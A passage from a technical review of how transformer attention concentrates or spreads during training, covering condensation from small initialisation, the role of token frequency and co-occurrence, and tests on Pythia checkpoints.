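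Whether attention stops narrowing depends on whether finite logits minimize the loss. If one token in the context supplies the whole answer, attention to other tokens doesn't help, so widening the logit gap always lowers the loss. If the best answer is a mixture, narrowing past a certain point raises the loss. The priority graph contains both cases, with infinite gaps between groups and finite gaps within them. In the nonlinear version of *JoMA*, the targets μ_j describe a mixture from the start, since they reflect how often each token occurs in a cluster of texts.

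The theories also differ in which parts of the model are trained alongside attention. Li and colleagues keep the output weights fixed, so a token's contribution to the prediction never changes. In *JoMA*, the hidden units are trained together with attention, and weak tokens gain attention as the units come to use them. Chen and colleagues describe another way attention can widen, through changes in the embeddings.

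Attention can narrow without limit even when the next token itself is not in the context. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, let every token predict one particular next token, as "bowl" might predict "soup". They first train the output weights on contexts of a single token, then freeze them and train attention. Attention converges to the token that predicts the answer if two conditions hold. That token must occur in the context at least as often as any other, and a single attention matrix must be able to rank the predictive token first in every training text, which rules out conflicts like the one between "red" and "blue". The model can also combine rankings it learns from different texts. If it learns to rank "red" above "blue" from one training text and "blue" above "then" from another, it eventually ranks "red" above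 "then" in texts it has never seen.

How long narrowing takes depends on the training method. With ordinary gradient descent and one competing token, the gradient shrinks in proportion to exp(−gap), where the gap is the difference between the two tokens' attention scores, so the gap grows only with the logarithm of time. Going from 99 to 99.99 per cent attention takes about a hundred times as long as reaching 99 per cent. Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices, makes the size of each update independent of the gradient's size. With the step sizes used in the proof, the sum of all updates can grow with the square root of training time t, and the remaining loss from misplaced attention shrinks roughly as exp(−c√t), for some constant c.

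### Late training in large models

In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) looked for continued narrowing in real language models. They measured the standard deviation of each head's logits, here called β, at checkpoints throughout training. If the pattern of the logits stays the same, a larger β means more concentrated attention.

Their theory predicts that β grows as the cube root of training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates of all steps. Once β is large, attention is split between tokens only in contexts where the two highest logits are nearly tied. In varied data, the fraction of such contexts shrinks in proportion to 1/β, and so does the remaining loss. The slope of the loss is then proportional to 1/β², and so is the rate at which β grows. This gives the cube root, so eight times as much training doubles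 the logits. The growth is much faster than logarithmic because new near-ties keep appearing in varied data, whereas a small fixed dataset soon has none left.

In Pythia-12B, the most concentrated heads broadly followed this curve late in training, while less concentrated heads grew more slowly or levelled off. Liu and colleagues saw similar growth in selected heads of Pythia-410M and Pythia-160M, and in a first-layer head of OLMo-2-13B, a model from another family. They compared the growth with a reference line by eye and did not fit an exponent for the heads, so the evidence for continued growth is stronger than the evidence for an exact cube root.

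*S³* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured average attention entropy at checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B on ten fixed texts, all of them a language model's written reasoning on mathematics problems. Entropy fell only within about the first 2 per cent of training steps, then stayed nearly flat.

The two findings are compatible. A head that divides its attention 99 to 1 between two tokens has an entropy of only 0.06, compared with 6.9 for uniform attention over 1,024 positions, so its logits can double without changing the average entropy much. Heads that level off also keep the average steady. But a steady average makes a large rebound of the kind *JoMA* describes unlikely, at least in this model and on this sort of text.

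*Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) reports the same early fall in every layer of a 16-layer language model, with the layers staying in largely the same order from most to least concentrated.

*DSV* (2025) found that attention kept narrowing for longer in a video generation model. The median sparsity of attention, roughly the share of positions that can be skipped for a query, rose from 0.81 at 50,000 training steps to 0.92 at 300,000.

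An individual head's attention can both narrow and widen during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces selected heads back through training. One head in a 410-million-parameter language model gave its target 6 per cent of its attention early on, 72 per cent at step 3,000 and 34 per cent at the end. A head in a 160-million-parameter model gave its target 85 per cent at step 3,000, 69 per cent at step 5,000 and 93 per cent at the end.

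A layer can also cover more tokens without any of its heads widening. In the artificial task used in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), all heads first concentrate on the most important pattern, and some later move to other patterns. Together the heads then cover more tokens, even if each stays as narrow as before.

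## How can a small random start lead attention to the most frequent token?

Most of the models discussed so far hold some part fixed while attention changes. Li and colleagues fix the output weights, for example, and in *Scan and Snap* each pair of tokens has its own logit, so there are no embeddings to train. Chen and colleagues train embeddings, attention parameters and output weights together, all from small random values. For almost any random start, attention in their model turns first towards the most frequent token.

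### The model and its data

The model has one attention layer with one head. It has no value matrix, no position information and no residual connection, so the output weights receive only the average of embeddings that attention computes. The model predicts only the token that follows the text, so the last token of the text is the only query token.

The texts come from the Markov chain introduced earlier, which repeats the current token with probability λ and otherwise draws one according to fixed frequencies π. Since the draw can return the current token again, the probabilities of the next token are:

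- P(i follows i) = λ + (1 − λ) π_i
- P(j follows i) = (1 − λ) π_j for any other token j

Token j takes up a share π_j of a long text, so its share of the attention from query token i is

π_j exp(z_ij) / Σ_m π_m exp(z_im)

In an example with λ = 0.8 and a vocabulary of four tokens, one token has frequency 3/4 and the other three have frequency 1/12 each. The frequent token follows itself with probability 0.95. After a rare token, the same rare token comes next with probability 0.82 and the frequent one with probability 0.15. A model that predicted these probabilities would have a loss of 0.34, compared with 1.39 for one that gives all four tokens equal probability.

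Without a residual connection, the query token can affect the prediction only through the attention weights. Uniform attention computes the same average for every long text, whatever its last token is, so the prediction is always the same. The model cannot learn that tokens repeat until its attention weights depend on the query token.

### Condensation

If all weights are zero, the gradient is zero as well, so this setting, the origin, is a critical point. A small random start lies close to it. The model there gives each of the d tokens a probability of about 1/d, while token j actually comes next with an overall probability of π_j. Context token k makes up a share π_k of the average that attention computes. The push on the link from context token k to next token j is therefore

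π_k (π_j − 1/d)

In the example, the push is 0.375 from the frequent token to itself, 0.042 from a rare token to the frequent one, and −0.125 from the frequent token to a rare one. The repetition probability λ doesn't appear, because uniform attention gives no information about which token came last.

In Im, Oh, Fang and Li's model, a residual connection passes the query token to the output, so the output weights first learn which token tends to follow which. In the model discussed here, the output weights can learn only how common each token is.

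Each link is the dot product of an embedding and a list of output weights. The push on the embedding is proportional to the output weights, and the other way round, so the two make each other grow. Near the origin only one pattern grows. In it, all embeddings lie along one shared direction α, with lengths proportional to π_k, and the output weights lie along the same direction in proportion to π_j − 1/d. The pattern grows exponentially at the rate

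μ = |π| · |π − 1/d|

where the bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of its squares. For the example, μ is 0.44, so the pattern becomes a thousand times larger in about 16 units of time. The rest of the random start hardly changes. The embeddings, which began as unrelated random lists, end up almost parallel, with the frequent token's nine times as long as the others.

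This process is called condensation. The data determine the relative lengths of the embeddings. The growth rate is the same in every direction of embedding space, so the random start determines the direction α.

Condensation depends on unequal token frequencies. If all tokens were equally common, π_j − 1/d would be zero and nothing would grow to first order. In a corpus where no token exceeds 5 per cent, μ is below 0.05, so the same growth would take more than eight times as long as in the example, and far longer if most of the text consisted of much rarer tokens.

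The attention parameters barely move during this time. The gradient for an embedding is of order ε, the initial scale, but the gradient for the query matrix is a product of five small factors and so is of order ε⁵. With ε = 0.01, the query gradient is a hundred million times smaller.

### A saddle point where the model predicts frequencies

As the embeddings and output weights grow, the predicted probability of the frequent token rises from 0.25. The weight updates shrink with the error and stop when the prediction reaches 0.75. The three rare tokens then share the remaining 0.25 equally, which is also correct on average, and the loss is 0.84.

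Chen and colleagues prove that this is a critical point when all the rare tokens are equally frequent. The model predicts the plain token frequencies π in every context. Its average error is zero, so the output weights and embeddings have zero gradient. The attention parameters also have zero gradient, because the query and key matrices are still zero and each one's gradient contains the other as a factor.

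The predictions are still wrong for each query token taken separately. The model always gives the frequent token a probability of 0.75, but the correct probability is 0.95 after another frequent token and 0.15 after a rare one. Weighted by how often each kind of query token occurs, these errors are +0.2 × 3/4 = +0.15 and −0.6 × 1/4 = −0.15, so they cancel. Changing the output weights would help after one kind of query token and do equal harm after the other, so any further improvement has to come from attention.

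### Why the frequent token gains

Because all the embeddings are now parallel, their attention-weighted average can vary only in length. Attending more to the frequent token makes the average longer, because that token has the longest embedding, and a longer average raises the frequent token's probability. Ideally, the average would be longer for frequent query tokens than for rare ones.

The attention parameters cannot do this separately for each token. A logit combines the query token's embedding with the key token's, and both have lengths proportional to frequency, so the logits must have the form

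z_ij = C π_i π_j

Training can adjust only C. A small rise in C lengthens the average in proportion to the query token's frequency, which is 3/4 for the frequent token and 1/12 for each rare one. Multiplying the weighted errors by these frequencies gives a gain of 0.15 × 3/4 = 0.1125 after the frequent token and a loss of 0.15 × 1/12 = 0.0125 after the rare ones. The gain is nine times as large as the loss, so training increases C.

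So rare query tokens also attend more to the frequent token, even though this makes the predictions after them worse. If every pair of tokens had its own logit, the logit from a rare query token to the frequent token would fall at this point. It rises instead because the tokens share their query and key matrices and their embeddings differ only in length. Later in training, changes in the embeddings weaken the focus on the frequent token.

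C also depends on the random initial values of the attention parameters, which could make it negative at first. Let u and v be the parts of the query and key matrices that act on the shared direction α. C is proportional to their dot product u · v, and near the saddle point they obey

du/dt = c v and dv/dt = c u

Adding and subtracting the equations shows that the sum u + v grows as exp(ct) while the difference u − v shrinks as exp(−ct). Since u · v = (|u + v|² − |u − v|²)/4, C eventually becomes positive unless the sum starts at exactly zero, which has probability zero. (According to the paper's proposition, the attention part has no shrinking directions, but the paper's equations give both rates, c and −c. This doesn't affect the conclusion.) The random start affects how long this takes and which direction the queries and keys share, but not which token gains attention.

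For the example, the paper's formula gives c = 0.134. If |u − v|² starts out three times as large as |u + v|², C is negative at first and turns positive after about 2 units of time. The attention parameters take about 52 units to grow a thousandfold, over three times as long as the embeddings take to grow by the same factor near the origin.

The formula for c contains λ and the square of the variance of the token frequencies. Attention therefore doesn't grow if tokens repeat only by chance (λ = 0) or if they are all equally common. In this model, the most frequent token gains attention because it is the best predictor of its own next occurrence.

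### Frequent query tokens focus first

For query token i, the logits of tokens j and m differ by C π_i (π_j − π_m). This difference is therefore 75 times as large for a query token that is 75 times as frequent as another. For four tokens with frequencies 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, the table shows the share of each query token's attention that goes to the most frequent token.

| Frequency of the query token | C = 0 | C = 10 | C = 100 |
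|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.19 | 0.750 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.750 | 0.802 | 0.983 |
| 0.01 | 0.750 | 0.761 | 0.844 |

At C = 10, the most frequent token already attends almost entirely to itself, because its logit for itself is 10 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 5.6. The rarest token's logit for the most frequent token is only 10 × 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.075, so its share of attention on that token rises by one percentage point.

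Chen and colleagues also show that the share approaches 1 for every query token as C goes to infinity. This limit is a property of the formula and doesn't predict where training ends, because the growth equation holds only near the saddle point, where the logits are small. A logit of 5.6 is well outside that range.

The four-token table also goes beyond the proof because its rare tokens have different frequencies. In the proof, each next token's score is π_j times a single shared multiplier. Matching the frequencies 0.75 and 0.19 requires a multiplier of about 2.5, while matching 0.05 and 0.01 requires about 40, so no single value fits all four tokens. If the output weights can take other proportions, there is still a critical point that predicts the frequencies, where each score equals the logarithm of the token's frequency. The embeddings can keep their lengths proportional to π at that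 point, which again gives logits proportional to π_i π_j. But the paper doesn't prove that training reaches such a point when the rare tokens have different frequencies.

### From the origin to the saddle point

The linear equations near the origin are accurate only while the weights are small, and the theorem about attention assumes that training has already come within a distance of order ε of the saddle point. Between these two stages, the weights grow from near zero to ordinary size, and neither linear approximation applies. The paper's main text states only that the weights "empirically" stay close to the condensed pattern during this time.

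An appendix gives a mathematical argument for one frequent token and equally frequent rare ones. It follows the weights in two steps:

1. Until the condensed pattern reaches a size that is still small but far larger than ε, all other components of the embeddings and output weights stay of order ε, and so do the attention parameters.
2. From then on, a single number s, the squared size of the pattern, approximately describes the model. It obeys ds/dt ≈ A s (π_1 − p_1), where π_1 is the frequent token's actual frequency, p_1 is the probability the model gives it, and A is a constant. As s grows, p_1 rises towards π_1 and the growth stops.

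In the example, A is 1.76 and p_1 starts at 0.25, so s initially grows at a rate of 1.76 × 0.5 = 0.88. This is twice the rate μ near the origin because s is a squared size.

The second step relies on a lemma that the attention parameters and the remaining components stay small. The appendix omits the lemma's proof, which it describes as similar to the proof for the first step. It then shows that training comes within a small fixed distance δ of the saddle point, but the theorem about attention requires a distance of order ε, which shrinks with the initial scale.

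A rough calculation suggests that this gap is minor in the example, although the theorem's starting condition strictly doesn't hold. In the last part of the approach, the remaining distance shrinks at a rate of about 0.73, over five times the growth rate of the attention parameters. With ε = 0.0001, the embeddings and output weights need about 13 units of time to close that distance. The attention parameters grow about fivefold in that time but are still small.

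When the rare tokens are equally frequent, the paper proves what happens near the origin and near the saddle point, and gives a nearly complete argument that training moves from the first to the second.

### Condensation followed by rank collapse

Several months earlier, Chen and Luo had described a similar sequence in a transformer that also has a value matrix and, after attention, a two-layer network with the smooth tanh function. The transformer sorts texts into two classes and represents each token by a fixed vector.

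The value matrix condenses onto the direction obtained by summing all token vectors in texts of one class and subtracting the sum for the other class. If every token has its own one-hot vector, a token's entry in this direction is proportional to its signed frequency (its count in one class minus its count in the other), as in the word embeddings that Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues studied. In next-token prediction, condensation depends on plain frequency instead.

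Growth from a small start is different here because the leading term of the loss multiplies three weight matrices. Their product along the condensing direction, E, obeys

dE/dt ≥ 3E^(4/3)

E's relative growth rate rises as E grows. For example, if E starts at 0.001, it becomes infinite under the equation by time 10, in the paper's rescaled units. The equation holds only while the weights are small, so real weights don't become infinite, but the result shows that training almost surely moves them out of the region near zero.

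Chen and Luo's proof of condensation also assumes that each hidden unit already contributes to E with the right sign, and that the contributions of any two units point less than 90 degrees apart. They prove that once these conditions hold, they persist for as long as the small-weight equations apply. They don't prove that training produces these conditions, but in an experiment nearly all of them held within the first 200 steps.

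The analysis of attention rests on a further assumption, that the other weights have almost stopped changing while the attention parameters are still small. The query and key matrices then obey

dW_Q/dt = F W_K and dW_K/dt = Fᵀ W_Q

where the matrix F is constant. F adds up, over the training texts, how much each token's contribution to the answer differs from the average contribution in its text. These are the same differences that appear in the general gradient on an attention logit. If F has a single direction of fastest growth, that direction eventually dominates, and both matrices approach rank one, meaning that a single direction describes each of them. Chen and Luo call this rank collapse.

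With rank-one matrices, a logit is the product of one number for the query token, one for the key token, and a common factor. Ordering the key tokens by logit therefore gives the same order for every query token with a positive number, and the reverse order for every query token with a negative number. In the special case of the logits C π_i π_j, each token's number is its frequency. Frequencies are positive, so the same key token has the largest logit for every query token.

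Chen and Luo tested the sequence on an artificial task. Each text had ten tokens, including one marker. Depending on the marker, the model had to output either the number right after it or that number plus one. They kept the token embeddings and the final output layer fixed and initialized the other weights randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.004, a fifth of the usual GPT value. The loss fell quickly while the value matrix and the two-layer network condensed, then stayed flat for a long time. During this plateau, the query and key matrices began to change, and their effective rank dropped sharply.

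The experiment supports the order of events, even though it differs from the theory by using the AdamW optimiser and many possible answers instead of two classes. The evidence that the other weights stop changing direction is weaker. Chen and Luo found that each matrix had almost the same direction at neighbouring time steps, but a slow drift would give much the same result.

The same stages appeared in a two-layer transformer with residual connections and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, trained on WikiText. So condensation and rank collapse can happen on real text when the initial weights are small, here with a standard deviation of about 0.007. The researchers examined the structure of the weight matrices, not which tokens received attention, so the result doesn't show whether attention turns to frequent tokens.

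Chen and colleagues also left out layer normalisation, which most large language models use to rescale each token's representation to a standard size before computing queries and keys. In their model, the condensed embeddings are parallel, and only their lengths reflect how frequent each token is. Rescaling them to the same length would make all the logits equal, so the mechanism could not work in the same form. Chen and colleagues leave the effect of layer normalisation to future work.

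## What does token frequency decide, and where do the accounts disagree?

In Chen and colleagues' model, all tokens first attend more to the most frequent one. In *Scan and Snap*, a token that appears before many different next tokens loses attention from the start of training. A word like "the" fits both descriptions, so the two results seem to contradict each other. Part of the conflict comes from the word "frequency", which can mean at least four things. The rest comes from the papers' different assumptions about the model and the data.

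### Four meanings of frequency

Take 1,000 short texts and a model that predicts only the word after each text, so that the last word is the only query token. In 400 of the texts the last word is "hot", and the next word is "soup" in half of these and "day" in the other half. The counts for five words could be:

| Word | Times as query token | All occurrences | Earlier in texts ending in "hot" | Of these, before "soup" | Of these, before "day" |
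|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10 | 5,000 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| hot | 400 | 450 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| year | 60 | 900 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| bowl | 5 | 150 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| ladle | 1 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Of the words here, "hot" has the highest query frequency, so more texts affect its attention logits than any other word's. "The" has the highest token frequency, which determines its share of attention while attention is still uniform. "Year" is six times as frequent as "bowl" overall, but it co-occurs with "hot" only a twelfth as often. "Ladle" is rare by every measure, but with "hot" it appears only before "soup", so its presence determines the next word. "The" appears equally often with each of the two next words, so its presence doesn't help predict which one follows.

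In ordinary training, query frequency and token frequency are almost equal. A language model predicts a next token at every position, so nearly every occurrence of a token also serves as a query. The two frequencies can differ in simplified models that predict only at the end of a text.

The papers' terms add to the confusion. Tian and colleagues call a preference for tokens with high co-occurrence "frequency bias" and a preference for tokens that appear before only one next token "discriminative bias." Neither term refers to token frequency, which drives the focus in Chen and colleagues' model.

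### How the focus on the frequent token fades

Chen and colleagues also find that attention later moves away from the frequent token. While all embeddings lie along one direction, a single number ℓ_i, the length of its embedding, describes each token. The logits are then

z_ij = g ℓ_i ℓ_j

where g is the combined strength of the query and key matrices. As g grows, the embeddings change too. Near the saddle point, Chen and colleagues prove that a weighted difference between the frequent token's length and the rare tokens' length grows exponentially. With one token of frequency 3/4 and three of frequency 1/12, this difference is proportional to ℓ_1 − 9ℓ_r, where ℓ_1 belongs to the frequent token and ℓ_r to each rare one. It starts at zero, because the frequent token's embedding is nine times as long as the others. After that, the frequent token's embedding lengthens and the rare ones shrink.

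Invented numbers illustrate how this can weaken the focus. With g = 10 and lengths of 0.9 and 0.1, a rare query token's logit for the frequent token exceeds its logit for a rare one by 10 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.8. This raises the frequent token's share of its attention from 75 to 87 per cent. If g doubles while the lengths change to 1 and 0.02, the gap falls to 0.39 and the share to 82 per cent. When the frequent token is the query, the same change raises the gap from 7.2 to 19.6, so it continues to attend to itself and only the rare tokens attend to it less.

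The theorem shows that the lengths move apart, but not that the rare embeddings shrink fast enough to outweigh the growth of g. The evidence that they do comes from an experiment with four tokens of frequencies 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. Between steps 350 and 550, every query token attended more and more to the most frequent token. Afterwards the other three attended to it less, and their embeddings shrank, then grew in new directions. The same cycle repeated with the second most frequent token. Chen and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that once the model has learned the most frequent token, the remaining ones form a smaller version of the same problem.

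They also trained the one-layer model on WikiText and TinyStories. In one WikiText example, the query token was "continue" and the input contained the three most frequent tokens in the corpus, including a whitespace token, and three medium-frequency tokens drawn at random. Attention first spread out, then focused on the whitespace, spread out again and finally settled on "continue". Each token occurred only once in the input, so these shifts reflect changes in the logits. A TinyStories example looked similar. A few examples can't establish how common the cycle is, and the WikiText example began with a spreading phase that the theory doesn't predict.

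### Which assumptions cause the disagreement

What the output weights have learned by the time attention starts to change matters more than how fast they learn relative to attention. In both accounts they learn before attention does, in one because they have a higher learning rate and in the other because all weights start very small. In *Scan and Snap*, the output weights already distinguish a "soup" context from a "day" context when attention starts to change, and "the" only makes the two more alike. In Chen and colleagues' model, they encode only how frequent each token is.

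The treatment of embeddings matters more. Suppose every pair of tokens had its own logit in Chen and colleagues' model, as in *Scan and Snap*. At the saddle point, their gradient formula then gives a push on z_ij proportional to

π_i π_j (π_i − R)(π_j − R)

where R is the sum of the squared token frequencies, 0.583 in the example. The push from the frequent token to itself is +0.0156, and the push from a rare query token to the frequent token is −0.0052. Rare tokens would turn away from the frequent token immediately.

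When all embeddings lie along one direction, training can change only the common factor of the logits. The push on that factor is the sum of the pushes from all token pairs, each weighted by π_i π_j. The frequent token's attention to itself contributes +0.0088, and the three rare query tokens' attention to the frequent token contributes −0.0010. The total over all pairs is +0.0069, so all the logits rise, including those from rare tokens to the frequent one.

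The data differ as well. In Chen and colleagues' Markov chain, a long text has the same mix of tokens whichever token comes next. Every token is therefore common under the definitions in *Scan and Snap*, so attention has no distinct tokens to move towards. Only the last token helps to predict the next one, and a residual connection would pass it directly to the output weights, so attention would add no useful information.

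Tian and colleagues, for their part, make all next tokens equally frequent. This removes the imbalance that produces the focus on frequent tokens. Take their kind of data, with "bowl" making up 40 per cent of the text before "soup" and "the" making up 40 per cent before both "soup" and "day". Let a model with small initialisation learn its embeddings and choose only between these two next words. Condensation then gives each context word an embedding proportional to

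(frequency of "soup" × share before "soup") − (frequency of "day" × share before "day")

If both next words are equally frequent, this is 0.2 for "bowl" and 0 for "the", so nothing pushes attention towards "the", even though the embeddings are trainable. If "soup" follows nine times out of ten, the values are 0.36 for "bowl" and 0.32 for "the". Real text is closer to the unbalanced case, since some words come next far more often than others.

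### An experiment to tell the accounts apart

A direct test would train two versions of the same one-layer model on the same Markov chain. One would learn embeddings from small random initial values, and the other would have a separate logit for every pair of tokens. The test would measure a rare query token's logit for the frequent token minus its average logit for the other tokens. Attention weights alone would be misleading, because the frequent token has a large share of the attention from the start.

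For the example with a repetition probability of 0.8, the equations predict that this difference rises and then falls with learned embeddings, but falls from the first steps with separate logits. Below a repetition probability of two thirds, it would rise briefly even with separate logits, until the output weights had learned how frequent each token is. This brief rise resembles the early preference for common words in the corpus formula of Im, Oh, Fang and Li. A higher learning rate for the output weights should shorten it, but should not remove a rise caused by shared embeddings.

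A second test could use data with both common and distinct tokens and vary how unevenly the next tokens occur. If imbalance among next tokens causes the early focus, common tokens should gain attention only when the imbalance is large enough.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues report such a comparison. Tian and colleagues came closest when they varied the ratio of the two learning rates, but they used separate logits throughout and measured only how attention spread among distinct tokens.

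### How much longer rare tokens take

*In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2023) calculates how token frequency affects training time in a model with one logit per pair. It studies in-context learning, in which a model infers a rule from examples in its input without changing its weights. Each input lists tokens, each with a number, followed by a query token whose number the model must predict. The numbers come from a random linear rule that changes with every input, so the model can reliably find the answer only by attending to earlier copies of the query token.

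There are K tokens, each with a fixed embedding at right angles to the others. The prediction is the average of the numbers in the input, weighted by attention. Only the attention logits change during training, and they start at zero. If a_m is the share of attention on token m, the average loss for query token k is half of

(1 − a_k)² + Σ_{m≠k} a_m²

In the unbalanced version, one token makes up a fixed share of the data and each of the others about 1/K. For example, if one token makes up half of the data and 50 rare tokens make up 1 per cent each, then at the start a rare query token's logit for the dominant token gets a push of −0.128, and its logit for its own copies gets a push of only +0.012. The quickest way to reduce the error is to stop attending to the dominant token, because it initially receives half of the attention. The calculation with separate logits for the Markov chain gives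 the same direction.

Huang and colleagues divide the rest of training for a rare query token into four phases. Their proof applies to large K, but its formulas give a rough picture for the 51 tokens in the example:

| Point in training | Logit for dominant token | Logit for own copies | Attention on dominant token | Attention on own copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| End of phase 1 | −2.0 | 0 | 12% | 2% |
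| End of phase 2 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 11% | 11% |
| End of phase 3 | −2.0 | 3.9 | 7% | 48% |
| End of phase 4 | about −2 | still higher | near 0% | near 100% |

In phase 1, the dominant token loses most of the attention it receives. Its logit then falls more slowly because it has little attention left to lose, and in phase 2 the growth of the query token's own logit becomes the main change. That logit grows faster in phase 3 as the query token's own copies receive a larger share of attention. In phase 4, the remaining error disappears. When the dominant token is the query, it needs only phase 4, because half of its attention is on its own copies from the start.

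Rarity slows a token down twice. A rare token is the query in only about 1/K of the inputs, and it gets only about 1/K of its own attention at first, so its own logit initially grows at a rate proportional to 1/K². In the example, the dominant token's own logit starts out growing about 500 times as fast. With learning rate η, reducing the error to within ε of its minimum takes at most a constant times

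- ln(1/√ε)/(ηε) steps for the dominant token
- K² ln K/η + K ln(K/√ε)/(ηε) steps for a rare token

For K = 51 and ε = 0.01, the second expression is about 180 times the first. These are upper limits with unspecified constants, so the actual ratio could be quite different, but the gap between the limits grows at least in proportion to K.

The limit for rare tokens has the same form as the one Huang and colleagues derive for data in which all K tokens are equally common. The dominant token adds phases to the process, but by this measure it does not slow learning, and the delay comes from each token's own rarity.

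With enough training, rare tokens reach the same accuracy as the dominant token, and nearly all of their attention goes to their own copies. The proof assumes inputs so long that even a rare token almost always appears many times. In ordinary text, a rare word often has no earlier copy, and in those cases the model couldn't use this strategy however long it trained.

### A learning speed proportional to frequency

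Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, a paper from April 2026, derive a similar effect for key tokens. They study recommender systems that use transformers to predict a user's next item from earlier ones, and they ask why such systems might promote items that are already popular. Early in training, the expected change in the key vector of token h at each step is approximately

(η/√d) p_h (q̄_h − q̄)

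Here p_h is how often h is the correct answer and, by assumption, also h's share of the user's history. q̄_h is the average query when h is correct, and q̄ is the average over all queries. The difference between the two averages determines the direction the key moves, and p_h multiplies its speed.

The formula depends on strong simplifications. Han and colleagues train only the key vectors, which all start out identical, and treat the queries as independent draws from a fixed distribution. They also replace the usual prediction loss with the negative logarithm of the attention on the correct token, so raising attention on that token directly lowers the loss.

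Even in this model, the keys of frequent tokens do not always move faster than those of rare tokens. With only two tokens, of frequencies 0.9 and 0.1, the rare token's average query is nine times as far from the overall average query as the frequent token's is. This exactly cancels the difference in frequency, so the two keys move at the same speed in opposite directions. Speed is proportional to frequency only if the tokens' average queries are equally far from the overall average, which is more plausible in a large vocabulary where no single token dominates.

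Han and colleagues then estimate how much the early lead raises a frequent token's attention. For example, two tokens might make up 10 and 1 per cent of the history and fit a query equally well. If the training time and learning rate give an exponent of 0.9 in the formula, the ratio of their attention rises from 10 to about 25. But a query can't fit every token better than average, and when a token fits worse than average, higher frequency makes its attention fall faster.

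The lead must also last until training ends, which Han and colleagues assume without proof. They argue that developers stop training when the average loss no longer improves much, and rare tokens contribute little to that average. This is plausible, but they report no experiments that test it. Their simplified loss is a form of logistic regression, which has no poor local minima, so training for long enough would remove any lead that came only from learning faster.

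### Speed and the final pattern

Query frequency mainly affects how fast a token's attention pattern is learned. A token that is often the query receives more updates, but in Huang and colleagues' model a rare query token ends up with the same pattern. With shared embeddings, updates from frequent query tokens also change the logits of rare ones, so frequency can temporarily affect the pattern as well. This is how rare tokens in Chen and colleagues' model first come to attend to the frequent token, before their attention shifts away from it.

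The final attention pattern depends more on how evenly a token is spread over next tokens than on how frequent it is, because the spread determines whether attending to the token improves the prediction. A frequent token gets a larger share of attention at the start of training and can temporarily become the focus, but frequency alone does not make it useful for prediction.

Co-occurrence can affect both how fast a token gains attention and how much it ends up with. In *Scan and Snap*, it determines how fast each distinct token gains attention. The token with the strongest co-occurrence keeps extending its lead over the others, though more and more slowly, so a difference in speed becomes a lasting difference in attention. In the model of Li, Huang and colleagues, by contrast, the frequency of each training text affects the final attention shares only when the texts conflict about which token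 should come first.

If training ends early enough, differences in learning speed can also remain in the final attention pattern. In Huang and colleagues' model, a rare token's own logit initially grows at a rate proportional to the square of the token's frequency. A rare token that is one-tenth as frequent as another therefore needs about a hundred times as many steps to make the same early progress.

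## Do the predictions hold in models with many layers and heads?

In many of the simplified models, each pair of tokens has its own attention logit, which researchers can track throughout training. A large language model has no single logit for each pair, because it has many heads and, above the first layer, a token's query and key also depend on the surrounding text. To test the theories at this scale, researchers have to summarise attention, which always loses some information.

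Testing the predictions also requires checkpoints from very early in training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes Pythia as the only available family of models with checkpoints early enough to show how induction heads emerge. The first OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late.

### The corpus formula in Pythia-1.4B

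*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* predicts the first attention updates from a matrix Q of corpus statistics. Im and colleagues compared this prediction with checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B in five steps:

1. Calculate Q from 100,000 texts in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and rescale each of its rows to length one.
2. Feed every token in the vocabulary to the model on its own, and record the representation that enters each layer.
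3. Multiply the query and key matrices of each head, average the products over all heads in the layer, and apply the result to every pair of recorded representations. This gives one number per pair of tokens, which stands in for z_ij.
4. Calculate the covariance matrix of these numbers and that of Q. Each covariance matrix shows which tokens have similar attention preferences.
5. Measure the cosine similarity between the two covariance matrices, for each layer and checkpoint.

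Early in training, the agreement was very strong in every layer except the first, even though the theorem gives the same Q for all layers. The agreement then faded, starting with the earlier layers, but much of it lasted a long time. Statistics from FineWeb, another collection of web text, gave very similar results. Pythia was trained on a third collection, the Pile, so the match doesn't depend on the details of one corpus.

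Im and colleagues also compared each layer's output with their formula for the value weights, and this time the early agreement included the first layer. Leaving out the MLP made little difference except in the first layer, so the first MLP seems to give the token representations much of their resemblance to the corpus statistics.

This complicates the result for attention, because step 3 places the query and key matrices between two copies of the token representations. If those matrices were random, the covariance in step 4 would on average be proportional to the covariance of the representations. Some of the agreement could therefore come from the representations even if attention had learned nothing. This would also explain why the agreement is missing only in the first layer, whose input has not yet passed through an MLP. Repeating the measurement with random query and key matrices would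 show how much of the agreement is due to attention.

Im and colleagues looked at each head separately in layers 2, 13 and 24. Heads in layer 2 took longer to reach a high similarity to the formula. In layer 13, the heads soon differed widely in how closely they still matched it, which suggests that heads specialise fastest in the middle of the model. This conclusion is tentative because the analysis covered only three layers.

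Even perfect agreement would not show which tokens attend to which. The covariance matrix stays the same if every logit changes sign, so a layer with all its preferences reversed would score just as high. Averaging over heads hides preferences that differ between them. Rescaling the rows of Q also prevents the test from checking the prediction that attention changes fastest for frequent query tokens. The test therefore can't show the order in which particular tokens separate, or whether common tokens separate before rare ones.

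### Next-token and masked-token training

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, studied how the training task affects the query and key matrices. They compared models that learn to predict the next token, such as GPT, with models that learn to fill in masked tokens, such as BERT. The product of a layer's query and key matrices is a single matrix W, and apart from the factor √d the logit is

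z_ij = x_iᵀ W x_j

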